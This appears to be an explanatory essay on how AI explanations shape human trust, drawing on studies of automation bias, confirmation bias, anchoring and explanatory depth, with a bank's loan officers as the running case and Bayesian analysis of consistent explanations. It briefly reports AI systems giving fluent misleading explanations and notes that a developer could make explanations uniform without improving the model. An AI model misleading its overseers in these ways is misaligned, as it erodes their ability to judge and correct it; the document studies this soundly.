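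The groups saw different kinds of information as well as different amounts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of amount. The third group saw how similar candidates had done in the exam, which looks like evidence about the candidate being assessed. Those few profiles might have won more trust than any number of charts. To isolate the effect of length, the bank would have to give officers the same facts and reasons in 20 words and in 200.

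Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, came closer to such a test. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict whether a candidate should be hired, first alone and then with a language model's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a short explanation with one line of reasoning, and a third also saw a longer explanation with three. In the first 20 cases, participants and the AI both knew the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also knew how well the candidate's personality suited the job, and the researchers told them that the AI did not.

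In those later cases, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. Seeing reasoning made people follow the AI more, but the long version had no measurable advantage over the short one, although the researchers note that studies of persuasion generally find longer arguments more persuasive. The experiment had no group with empty reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of seeing some reasoning from the effect of what the reasoning said.

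The participants' extra knowledge also helped them less when they saw reasoning. Between the first 20 cases and the next 20, their accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning made people use less of what they knew. For example, an applicant might tell a loan officer that she starts a better-paid job next month, but the officer might give the new job too little weight after reading three fluent paragraphs about her current salary.

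The differences in gain probably overstate this. In the first 20 cases the AI was more accurate than people working alone, so people who saw reasoning and followed the AI more did slightly better from the start and had less left to gain. But the agreement rates don't have this problem. People who saw reasoning still followed the AI more often after learning that it lacked an important fact, even though they had already made their own decision.

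Together, the bar exam and hiring experiments suggest that the kind of detail in an explanation may matter more than the amount. A bank could therefore shorten its explanations without making its officers less likely to accept errors.

### Sounding like an expert

Readers who can't check an explanation may judge it by whether it sounds like an expert wrote it. This shortcut is often reasonable with people, because learning to write like a credit analyst takes years. But a language model can write in that style whether its answer is right or wrong. The bar exam experiment did not test this effect, because every group saw the university's name.

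In *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan showed 205 people exam-style questions with an AI system's answers and explanations, and asked how much they trusted each answer. Most of the answers were wrong and came with misleading explanations. People trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones when they said they had based their rating on the explanation, but trusted wrong answers much less when they said they had relied on what they already knew. Misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert communication and the question was hard.

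Younger people and those with less formal education showed the smallest difference in trust between right and wrong answers. The researchers also list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, because they trusted wrong answers more than other groups did. But their trust also dropped sharply from right answers to wrong ones. In signal detection terms, they seem to have had a laxer criterion rather than worse discrimination. A warning that made them more sceptical overall might help them, whereas people who hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones would need better ways of checking.

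Trust fell by less than half a point on a seven-point scale as people worked through the questions. Fan and colleagues also report a steeper fall after runs of misleading explanations that people had detected. They counted a misleading explanation as detected if the person gave it a low trust rating, so this result is partly circular. Someone who gives everything low ratings will have long runs of "detections" followed by more low ratings.

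The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the wrong answers would have received on their own. It also can't fully separate the effect of expert style from that of content, because an explanation of a wrong answer has to make different claims from an explanation of a right one. The bank could test style directly by writing two versions of each explanation, one in plain words and one in a credit analyst's vocabulary, with the same reasons in both. It would then attach both versions to correct and incorrect predictions. If officers accept more of both the correct and the incorrect predictions when they read the analyst's version, they are responding to its style.

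### Quality that spills over to the model

Psychologists call it a halo effect when a good impression of one quality influences judgements of others. Correll and colleagues credit Cabitza and colleagues with the observation that this effect can also affect judgements of AI, as readers may think a model is about as good or as bad as its explanation even when they have too little evidence to say so.

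In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied whether an image classifier's explanations made sense to humans and asked people how accurate the classifier was. People who saw weak explanations significantly underestimated its accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it.

This comes close to an isolating test, because the question has a known answer that does not depend on the explanation. The bank could show two groups of officers the same 100 old files with the same predictions and outcomes. One group would see sensible reasons, such as income, and the other would see odd ones, such as the day of the week the applicant applied. If the second group says the model got fewer of the 100 right, the difference must come from the explanations.

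A bad explanation can still be a good reason to trust a classifier less. The classifier that sorted posts about religion by words in their headers did well on its test posts, but for reasons that would not hold elsewhere. Someone who sees those reasons is probably right to expect it to fail on posts from another website, but wrong to conclude that it got fewer of the test posts right. Nourani and colleagues found the error about test posts, so their result should not discourage anyone from taking bad reasons seriously.

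The published result also concerns bad explanations lowering estimates. A bank should worry more about good explanations raising them, but the evidence for that effect is less direct. In the bar exam experiment, the group that saw everything was the most satisfied with the explanation and trusted the model most. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would extra detail that raised each rating separately.

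### When explanations leave trust unchanged or lower it

Explanations do not always raise trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), they lowered self-reported trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time, made no difference for one that was right 3% of the time, and did not raise trust in any condition. Ahn and colleagues added bar charts to predictions about speed dating, but the charts had no reliable effect on how far people followed the model.

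*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports higher trust scores with explanations than in a baseline phase without them, whether the explanations were given as rules, visuals or ordinary language. One of the scores that rose was familiarity with the system. People become familiar with a system by using it, even without explanations, so some of the rise may have come from practice.

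The clearest difference between the two groups of studies is how much other evidence people had about the AI. With the meal app, the bar exam model and the hiring recommendations, nobody told participants which outputs were correct, and explanations raised trust or agreement. In the pension experiment, everyone saw the right answer after each practice case, and empty explanations did not make people more satisfied than no explanation. When a classifier was wrong 97% of the time, people could see that it was unreliable, and explanations did not restore their trust. This pattern would make sense if people judge an AI by its explanations when they have no record of its performance.

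How much people already trust the system may matter too. Explanations have little room to raise trust in a classifier that is nearly always right, but a strange-looking explanation can still lower it. The hiring experiment shows a similar limit. Long reasoning raised agreement with the AI by only 2 percentage points in the first 20 cases, where people shown no reasoning already agreed 88.7% of the time, and by 4.4 points in the later cases, where they agreed 77.3% of the time. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which people tended to trust algorithmic recommendations without any explanation of how the algorithm worked.

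A loan officer doesn't learn until much later whether a borrower repaid, so she resembles the participants who never saw the right answers. If the pattern holds, explanations will probably influence her more than they would someone who gets quick feedback. But the experiments behind the pattern also differed in task, in the kind of explanation and in what they measured. The speed-dating experiments don't fit the pattern well, because some of those participants never learned the outcomes either. The speed-dating charts only listed features, while the hiring participants read an argument for the prediction, so the form of the explanation may matter as well. The bank could test both effects by giving some officers lists of features and others written arguments for the same predictions, and telling half of each group after every file whether the borrower repaid.

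## Recognising the biases a reader brings

A loan officer's habits of judgement also influence how an explanation affects her. Psychologists call such a habit a cognitive bias when it leads to systematic errors. Suppose an officer in the bank's test opens the file of a borrower who later defaulted. The file records three missed payments, but the model predicts "unlikely to default" and gives steady employment and a good income as its reasons. The officer accepts the prediction.

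She might have followed the model simply because the suggestion came from a machine (automation bias), or read no further because she had already decided to lend (confirmation bias). She might still have been judging the model by its good first week (anchoring), or have thought she understood how it worked when she didn't (the illusion of explanatory depth). In all four cases she would click "accept", but a remedy for one bias may do nothing for the others.

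Bertrand and colleagues systematically reviewed research on cognitive biases and explainable AI (XAI) in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (2022). A 2024 survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concludes that explanations can lead people to overtrust a model even when the model or the explanation is poor. Expertise does not always prevent misplaced trust, since the survey cites a study in which both AI experts and novices had unwarranted faith in numbers.

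### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. It can lead a person to adopt a wrong suggestion, as the officer did, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An explanation could help her notice either error, but only if she reads it, and she has less reason to read it if she trusts the system. In the position paper *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) point out that users who believe an AI is generally reliable may see little value in reading its explanations.

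Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images, this time with an AI system's estimate and some explanations of it on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for direct DNA sequencing. They counted a case as automation bias if an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

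In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, or about 7%, the expert changed a right answer to a wrong one in line with the AI. In another 29, the expert changed a wrong answer to a right one, also in line with the AI. Experts who crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI were therefore wrong more often than right. The AI still made experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, it reduced their average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

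The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong from the start. The share of initially correct answers that experts changed after wrong advice must be higher. But nobody assessed the images a second time without the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day might well estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI.

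The experts assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown. Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe. But the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, even if all the cases are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

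Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance was about 0.18 lower for people with more than 15 years of experience than for those with less than five. Relying on it less protects them against bad advice but may also make them miss good advice.

Making people think before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked them less. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to switch to the AI's answer, which raises the question of whether deciding first also makes people reject good advice. Spillner's group later compared deciding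 first with seeing the advice from the start, in *Not All Trust is the Same*, and found that deciding first made people accept more incorrect advice. A bank that adopts this approach should test it on its own officers.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. It can affect how closely someone reads an explanation and what they conclude from it.

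Spillner and colleagues (2025) studied how closely people read. They analysed 283 people who did the student-dropout task and decided both before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. People spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. In one of the explanations, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the clearly wrong answer. Of the people who got this test, 87% missed the instruction.

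That figure comes from the easiest case in the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. The researchers did not hide such an instruction in any case where the AI disagreed, so nobody knows how many people would have found it there. A quick second decision also doesn't prove bias, because people have less to think about when the AI has just confirmed their answer. The finding still matters for the bank, because an officer who makes the same mistake as the model will probably skim the explanation that might have revealed it.

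In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what people conclude when they do look closely. The study concerns scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

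Researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found evidence for any of the AI's claims, whether or not that evidence supported its conclusion. A loan officer might similarly confirm that an applicant has worked for the same firm for ten years, and then feel surer that she will repay.

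The 106 people who saw the AI's answers averaged 73% to 74% in final accuracy, just below the AI itself. A separate group of ten who did the research without seeing those answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than anyone in the first group. This is consistent with the AI's answers drawing people towards its own accuracy, raising weak researchers' scores and lowering those of strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish it.

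Confirmation bias is one possible reason that confidence rose, but the questions were also hard, and a non-expert searching online might find material that makes the wrong answer look right even if she has never seen the AI's answer. Testing a larger group without the AI's answers could show how often that happens.

Feature attributions can similarly affect beliefs about the subject itself. In *Expl(AI)ned* (2021), Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz showed people LIME explanations and found that participants asymmetrically adjusted their beliefs about which information mattered, a pattern the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. For example, an officer who thinks income decides everything might feel vindicated when income tops the list but hardly change her mind when it comes last.

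Showing people the case for both answers may help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four questions each with help from an AI chatbot. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the answer the AI favoured. Someone who started out 50% confident in that answer would have ended at about 74% on average, compared with 83% for someone who had not read the arguments. The group that read both arguments was also more accurate on questions the AI got wrong.

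However, the researchers found no reliable improvement in overall accuracy, and they had not planned the analysis of the AI's wrong answers in advance. They also found no reliable sign that the arguments helped people adjust more to right answers than to wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the arguments may have changed people's criterion more than their discrimination. People who read the arguments also gave somewhat worse probability estimates, because the AI was usually right and they trusted it too little.

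Bertrand and colleagues' review covers other proposed remedies, including showing the AI's prediction or explanation later and adding estimates of the AI's uncertainty. Showing the prediction later would at least stop the officer from starting with it as a belief and then trying to confirm it.

### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when the first information a person receives influences their later judgements too much. A loan officer might anchor on the model's estimate that an applicant has a 20% risk of default and adjust too little from that figure. She might also anchor on her early experience of the model and keep trusting or distrusting it regardless of how it performs later.

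The pathology experiment tested the first kind. Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts each expert's final estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. Leaving out a constant, it was:

$$\text{final estimate} \approx 0.55 \times \text{own estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI estimate}$$

The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Its weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The AI's estimate still influenced experts when it was worse than their own, though less strongly.

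Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, tested the second kind. Participants checked whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, using an AI system that searches cooking videos. Everyone checked the same rules, but some people started with the ones the system handled well and others with the ones it handled badly. Only some people in each group saw explanations.

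People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do. The strengths-first group judged the system's strengths more accurately, but a person also needs to know where a system fails in order to catch its errors.

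First impressions of a system can last. According to *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review of how people make decisions with language models, people usually keep or strengthen their existing beliefs and rebuild them only when they meet new or contradictory information. A loan officer gets very little of this information because loan outcomes take so long to arrive.

More time and more knowledge have both reduced anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) reports an experiment in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, but it was right on only 66.5% of the test cases. They varied the time allowed for each decision and included some cases in which the AI was wrong but people knew enough to correct it. People were less able to move away from the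 AI's answer when they had less time, and relevant knowledge made it easier. But Rosbach and colleagues cite research on consumers' price judgements in which time pressure made no difference to anchoring, so extra time may not help with every task.

The bank could reduce anchoring on early experience by training new officers on a mix of correct and incorrect predictions in random order. Officers would still form first impressions, but a run of easy files would not shape all of those impressions.

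### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe that they understand how something works better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants in their study rated their understanding of everyday devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after having to explain them or answer questions about them. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts such as the names of capitals, because people can easily tell whether they know a capital, but not whether they fully understand how a bicycle works.

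*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand a system. They mistake having seen an explanation for being able to remember it. They also think that if they can name a system's parts, they know how the parts work together. And they seldom have to explain anything complicated, so they rarely find out what they don't know.

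A feature attribution can lead readers to mistake knowing which factors a model uses for knowing how it uses them. A loan officer who has seen "income" and "credit score" listed on fifty files may think she knows how the model decides. But the model might treat a low income as a serious problem only when the loan is large. Each list gives the weight of income for one applicant, but not that rule.

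Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion with a lending task. Participants acted as private lenders on a loan website and saw 16 applications, each with a model's prediction of default. The model combined 100 decision trees and was 83% accurate. Shading showed how much each input had counted, based on Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. The researchers watched 40 people do the task and then ran it online with 107 more, none of whom needed technical knowledge. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model fell after the researchers examined that understanding.

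A fall in ratings alone is not conclusive, because a hard enough test can lower the confidence of people who understand something fairly well. The evidence would be more convincing if the people who gave the worst answers had started out as confident as those who gave the best.

The best-supported remedy for the illusion is to ask people to explain the model themselves or predict what it will do. This is cheap enough for a bank to use in training. But these experiments measured how well people thought they understood, and an officer who becomes less sure of her understanding may still accept a wrong prediction.

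### Finding out which bias was at work

The bank knows only the final decision of the officer who accepted the loan despite three missed payments. It can learn more from what she decided before she saw the prediction and from asking her a few questions afterwards.

| Possible cause | What to ask or try | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | What did she decide before she saw the prediction, and why did she change it? | She had refused the loan because of the missed payments, and switched without finding any reason to discount them |
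| Confirmation bias | How does she judge equally good reasons for the opposite prediction on a similar file? | She had already decided to lend, and she finds faults in the opposing reasons that she overlooked in the agreeing ones |
| Anchoring on early experience | How often has the model been wrong lately? | Her answer fits her first weeks with the model and not its recent record |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | What would the model predict if this applicant were self-employed? | She answers confidently but wrongly, and then rates her understanding lower |

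Her first decision is the most useful of these clues. If she had refused the loan before she saw the prediction, she cannot have accepted the prediction to confirm her own view. If she had approved the loan, the model did not change her mind, although it may have stopped her from checking again.

More than one bias can contribute to the same decision. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers may have taken a belief from the AI and then looked for evidence to support it, which would be automation bias followed by confirmation bias. People can also invent reasons after the fact, so the bank should look for a pattern over many files before it draws conclusions about an officer. The bank could test for anchoring better by varying the order in which new officers see the model's errors than by asking them about it.

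### Rejecting a model that is right

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's output even when it is better than the alternative, and it leads to underreliance. Suppose the model correctly predicts that an applicant will repay, but a loan officer remembers one of its embarrassing mistakes and rejects the application. The bank loses a good customer and probably never learns of the error.

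People often reject good advice. In the student-dropout data, Spillner and colleagues found that people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 48% of the time, while people who were right switched to its incorrect answer 34% of the time. This gives a *d′* of 0.36 and a criterion of +0.23, so people could somewhat tell good advice from bad but tended to reject both. The published rates imply that the AI was right in roughly 60% of disagreements, whereas people's final answers in those cases were right in only about 55%. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the AI's answer, though they got no feedback that could have shown them this.

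Bad first impressions can have the same effect, as they did for people who saw the cooking-video system's weaknesses first. Nourani and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

But people may reject an algorithm's advice because they tend to give their own judgement more weight than anyone else's, rather than because they are averse to algorithms. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, but moved about 45% of the way in experiments with algorithmic advice. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people sometimes prefer algorithms, a tendency researchers call algorithm appreciation. To tell the two explanations for rejection apart, the bank could present the same risk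 estimate to some officers as the model's and to others as a senior colleague's. If both groups reject it equally often, aversion to algorithms is not the reason.

A remedy for overreliance can make underreliance worse. In the student-dropout data, people with previous experience of AI followed its wrong advice less often than people without it (32% against 40%), but they also followed its correct advice slightly less often (47% against 51%). The bank should check both figures before concluding that a warning or a training course has worked.

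### When following the model may be reasonable

Reading explanations takes time, and researchers disagree about whether people who skip them are biased. Beretta and Rinzivillo argue that choosing what to read is a basic feature of human thinking, not a failure of attention. People look for information they expect to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. But Beretta and Rinzivillo also say that biases distort these expectations, so a reader can be right to skip some explanations but skip the wrong ones.

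A simple calculation supports the people who skimmed when the AI agreed with them. Suppose an officer and a model are each right on 80 of 100 files, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 64 files and both wrong on 4, and they will disagree on the other 32. When they agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time, whereas one of them is wrong in every disagreement. An officer with limited time should spend most of it on the disagreements.

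The calculation changes if she and the model tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both put too much weight on income. If both are wrong on 12 files instead of 4, they are wrong 14% of the time when they agree. Her time-saving habit would then lead her to miss 12 of the model's 20 errors, because no disagreement would warn her about them.

"Anchoring" is an even more doubtful label when the anchor is good advice. Collins raises this question about the experiment on students' performance in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* The participants had been told that the AI was 85% accurate and had seen it reach that figure in practice, so they had good reason to follow it. The pathology result is open to the same doubt. Rosbach and colleagues mention that it is generally rational to give well-meant, independent advice a weight of about 50%, and their experts gave the AI's advice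 44%. The AI still influenced the experts when it was worse than they were, which is better evidence of bias but not decisive, because they could not know for certain when it was worse.

Saving effort is a poor explanation for why the freelancers became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question, and some of them could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The bank could check whether saving effort explains its officers' mistakes by comparing small loans with large ones. An officer who is sensibly saving effort should read more carefully when more money is at stake. If she does so but still accepts as many wrong predictions, lack of effort is not the problem.

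## Deciding how much consistency is worth as evidence

A loan officer who wants to save effort needs quick signs that a model deserves her trust. One of the easiest to notice is that it keeps giving the same reasons. Suppose she runs the same application twice, and the model lists credit score and income both times. She is right to trust it more only if a bad model would have been less likely than a good one to repeat its reasons.

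### What a repeated explanation is worth

Call a system sound if it predicts default for good reasons and reports those reasons faithfully, and unsound if it doesn't. Suppose the officer starts out 60% confident that the bank's system is sound. Suppose also that a sound system gives the same reasons again 90% of the time, and an unsound one 60% of the time. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her confidence after a repeat:

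$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{repeat}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.69$$

If the reasons change instead, her confidence should fall much further than a repeat would have raised it:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{change}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 0.27$$

Out of 100 such systems, 60 are sound, and 54 of those repeat their reasons. Of the 40 unsound systems, 24 also repeat theirs. So 54 of the 78 systems that repeat their reasons are sound, compared with 6 of the 22 that change them. A sound system is one and a half times as likely as an unsound one to repeat its reasons, while an unsound system is four times as likely as a sound one to change them. Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't help her judge whether a system is sound.

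If the unsound system also repeats itself 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the officer should stay at 60% whether or not the explanation repeats. This may often be the case in practice, because many prediction models, good or bad, always return the same output for the same input. Running a file again then tests little more than whether the explanation method is stable. Consistency can even be evidence against a system. An unsound system that prints "credit score and income" for everyone always repeats itself, so a repeat should lower her confidence slightly, to 57%.

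How much ten repeats in a row should raise her confidence depends on whether the runs are independent tests. If they are, with a sound system having a 90% chance of repeating itself each time and an unsound one a 60% chance, ten repeats raise her confidence to about 99%. But the same percentages could also mean that nine sound systems in ten and six unsound ones in ten always repeat themselves, while the rest never do. In that case the first repeat raises her confidence to 69% and the other nine add nothing, and she can't tell from the ten runs which case applies.

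### When agreement between sources counts

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when fairly unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can become very probable, because false witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same falsehood. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, explain why this works only if the sources are independent and partially reliable. In their example, one source says that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but that means little if the sources agreed on it beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

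Suppose 20% of loan applicants like this one default, and three analysts who examined different records all predict that she will. Each analyst is twice as likely to predict default for someone who will default as for someone who won't. The first prediction raises the probability of default from 20% to 33%, the second to 50% and the third to 67%. If the second and third analysts merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 33%.

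Under the usual definition of independence, agreement between independent witnesses adds no support for a claim if each report is worthless on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a short proof of this, contrary to the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who thought such agreement could make a story credible even if no single report had any credibility. If one report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness must be equally likely to make that report whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying 1 by 1 still gives 1, however many witnesses agree. But *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the result does not hold when testimonies also agree on incidental details, and *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) argues that such theorems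 have limited significance for the theory of knowledge.

The more coherent of two stories is not always the more probable, even when the sources are independent and partially reliable. Bovens and Hartmann proved this, and Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005) gives a different proof. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) explains Olsson's result with two witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable or a guesser, and the probability that a guesser makes the claim equals the probability that the claim was true before any testimony.

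Suppose two auditors separately investigate which input contributed most to a prediction, and both name the postcode. Each auditor has a 50% chance of being reliable. Before they reported, the postcode had a 10% chance of being the right answer if there were ten equally likely inputs, or a 50% chance if there were two. Earlier evidence might also have made it 90% likely. The table applies the witness model to these three cases.

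| Probability of "postcode" before the reports | Probability after both auditors name it | Probability that a given auditor is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 51% |

The agreement is most striking in the first row, because two guessers would rarely pick the same input out of ten. But the claim is most probable in the last row, where it was already nearly certain before the auditors agreed. The auditors' probable reliability rises steadily as their agreement gets more striking. Schubert and Olsson argue that coherence is more closely linked to the reliability of sources than to the truth of what they say, although the link to reliability can also fail when several witnesses make different claims.

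Running one model twice is more like questioning one witness twice than like questioning two witnesses. Schubert and Olsson analyse this case by adapting a probability model from Bovens and Hartmann in which either all the reports are reliable or none are. Agreement can still be evidence of reliability. If a single auditor chooses among ten equally likely inputs and names the postcode both times, the probability that he is reliable rises from 50% to 91%. But this calculation assumes that an unreliable auditor guesses afresh each time. If he guesses once and sticks to it, the second report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

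An unsound model usually repeats its mistakes. If it gives the postcode too much weight on Monday, it will do the same on Thursday, unless someone has retrained it. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question, so five identical answers show that the first was not a fluke, but it could still be wrong because any error the model learned in training affects all five. Asking another company's model is a better check, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

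### How people judge consistent sources

People reward consistency. In an experiment in *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011), 64 people estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. They knew the number was the same in both, and they got no feedback between the two estimates. Another 32 people each chose one of two estimators to do a third task, and earned more if that person did it well. They saw only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Three quarters of them chose the person whose answers were closer together.

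This would have been a sensible choice in the control group, where 72 people made the same two estimates and nobody selected anyone. The further apart a person's two estimates were, the larger their total error tended to be (*r* = 0.43). But some of that correlation is arithmetic, because two estimates of the same number that are 100 apart must have a total error of at least 100, whatever the right answer is. Someone who answers 150 both times is perfectly consistent but still far too low.

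When estimators knew about the selection, their two answers differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 in the control group, and their consistency no longer correlated reliably with their accuracy. Someone who is bad at the task can repeat a first answer as easily as someone who is good at it.

Falk and Zimmermann conclude in a later article, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), that consistency is associated with skill and that others value it for this reason. The estimators who wanted to be selected are probably the better comparison for an AI system on sale to banks. A developer who knows that customers dislike explanations that change can make them more uniform without improving the model. In the first calculation above, this would raise an unsound system's chance of repeating itself from 60% towards 90%, and at 90% a repeat would no longer be evidence that the system is sound.

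The wish to look consistent can also make a source less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl and gave them the average estimate of an earlier group as a guide. About half had already written down an estimate, which the experimenter had recorded. Their final answers were further from the earlier group's average than everyone else's, and they earned less as a result. A bank that treated every change in its model's reasons as a fault might similarly discourage its developers from correcting bad reasons.

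Researchers have compared what people believe about consistency in eyewitness testimony with how well it predicts accuracy. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), Brewer and colleagues asked potential jurors which behaviours on the witness stand suggest that testimony is accurate or inaccurate. The jurors considered statements that contradicted earlier ones the strongest sign of inaccuracy. In a second study, people watched a film of a robbery and gave two interviews about it, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in their overall accuracy.

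That is a correlation of about 0.32 at most. If both scores followed bell curves, about 60% of the more consistent half of witnesses would also be in the more accurate half, compared with 50% by chance. The number of contradictions and the overall agreement between interviews predicted accuracy better together than either did alone. But consistency about one aspect of the crime did not predict accuracy about the others. If the same is true of written explanations, one that contradicts itself about how long an applicant has been in her job may still be right about her debts.

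Schubert and Olsson cite evidence that people find a witness more credible when other witnesses agree with her, but that her agreement with her own earlier statements matters more. Agreement among independent witnesses should arguably count for more, since one witness can repeat her own mistake without any coincidence. In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* notes that US juries are told to treat consistency as critical, even though inconsistencies appear whenever people rely on memory. A model that receives the same file twice doesn't have to remember it, so a change in its reasons must have another cause. The weak correlation between consistency and accuracy in eyewitnesses is therefore no reason to ignore such a change.

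### When the explanation fits what the reader believes

The officer may also trust a system more because it agrees with her. Experiments on confirmation bias suggest that people take this too far, but some extra trust is rational if she is good at her job. Suppose now that a sound system is right about 90% of applicants and an unsound one about 60%. If the officer is right with probability *r*, the system is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then on a yes-or-no question they agree with probability

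$$P(\text{agree}) = ra + (1 - r)(1 - a)$$

The first term covers the files that both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong. Their errors are independent if the system is no more likely to err on a file she gets wrong than on any other. The table starts from the same 60% confidence that the system is sound.

| Officer's accuracy | Agreement with a sound system | Agreement with an unsound system | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
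|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 74% | 56% | 66% | 47% |
| 95% | 86% | 59% | 69% | 34% |

An officer who is right half the time learns nothing from agreeing with a system, because she would agree equally often with a sound system and an unsound one. An officer who is right 80% of the time learns a little from each file. If she and the system agree on all ten files she reviews, her confidence that the system is sound should rise to about 96%. If they agree on seven, her confidence should reach only about 69%, because she would agree with even an unsound system on five or six.

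The last row also shows what happens if she is right 80% of the time but believes she is right 95% of the time. When the system agrees with her, she ends up at 69% instead of the correct 66%. When it disagrees, she drops to 34% instead of the correct 47%. In this example, overconfidence lowers her trust after a disagreement more than it raises her trust after an agreement.

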